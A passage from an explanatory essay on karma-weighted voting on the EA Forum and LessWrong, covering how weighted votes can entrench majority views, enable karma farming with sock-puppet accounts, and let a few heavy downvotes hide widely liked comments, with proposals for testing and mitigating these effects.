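Howard (2025), in *Poll*, worried that karma-weighted votes lead to groupthink on the EA Forum. People with popular views get more karma, which gives them stronger votes, which they use to reward the same views. Suppose 60 members hold one view and 40 hold another. If members of the majority reach 1,000 karma each and members of the minority reach 100, their strong votes are worth six and three points respectively. The majority's share of the voting power then rises from 60 to 75 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

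Vote weight rises slowly with karma, which limits this effect. Nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma when one member, in the discussion *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, was shocked that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The highest vote weight anyone actually had would therefore have been nine on the current scale. Trust propagation may have no such limit, and Ann's share in the example shows how much power one founding member can keep.

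People can also earn a good score in order to misuse it. Someone could use an LLM to write agreeable comments from 100 accounts until each had ten karma, and would then control 200 points' worth of strong votes. The file-sharing attackers did something similar when they supplied good files to gain trust. LessWrong's moderators review newcomers' first contributions, which makes the attack slower and harder. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite simulations of Community Notes in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

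Weighted votes can also hide a comment that most voters like. Suppose six people upvote a comment with two points each, and two people downvote it with nine-point strong votes. Three-quarters of the voters approve, but the comment's score is −6. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, an EA Forum debate, one member says that a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly sink a reasonable comment about animal welfare. Another compares such downvoting to cloture, a vote to end debate that usually requires much more than a bare majority.

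One defender of weighted votes in the same debate usually agrees when a post's score falls below zero, and says that scaling votes with karma helps make moderating the forum sustainable. Critics replied that volunteers moderate a much busier Reddit community about spreadsheets. A supporter of weighted votes pointed out that a spreadsheet community is unlikely to face a surge of argument like the one after FTX collapsed. The critics' better question was whether steep weights give better results than mild ones, and nobody in the debate had evidence either way.

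To check whether weighted votes hide useful comments, forum staff could recalculate old scores with every vote worth one point, then ask specialists with different views on AI risk to rate the comments that only weighted voting had hidden. Meanwhile, a forum could keep weighted votes for ranking but hide a comment only if most voters, counted equally, had voted against it. A comment with six upvotes and two downvotes would then stay visible, even if the downvotes carried enough weight to rank it low.
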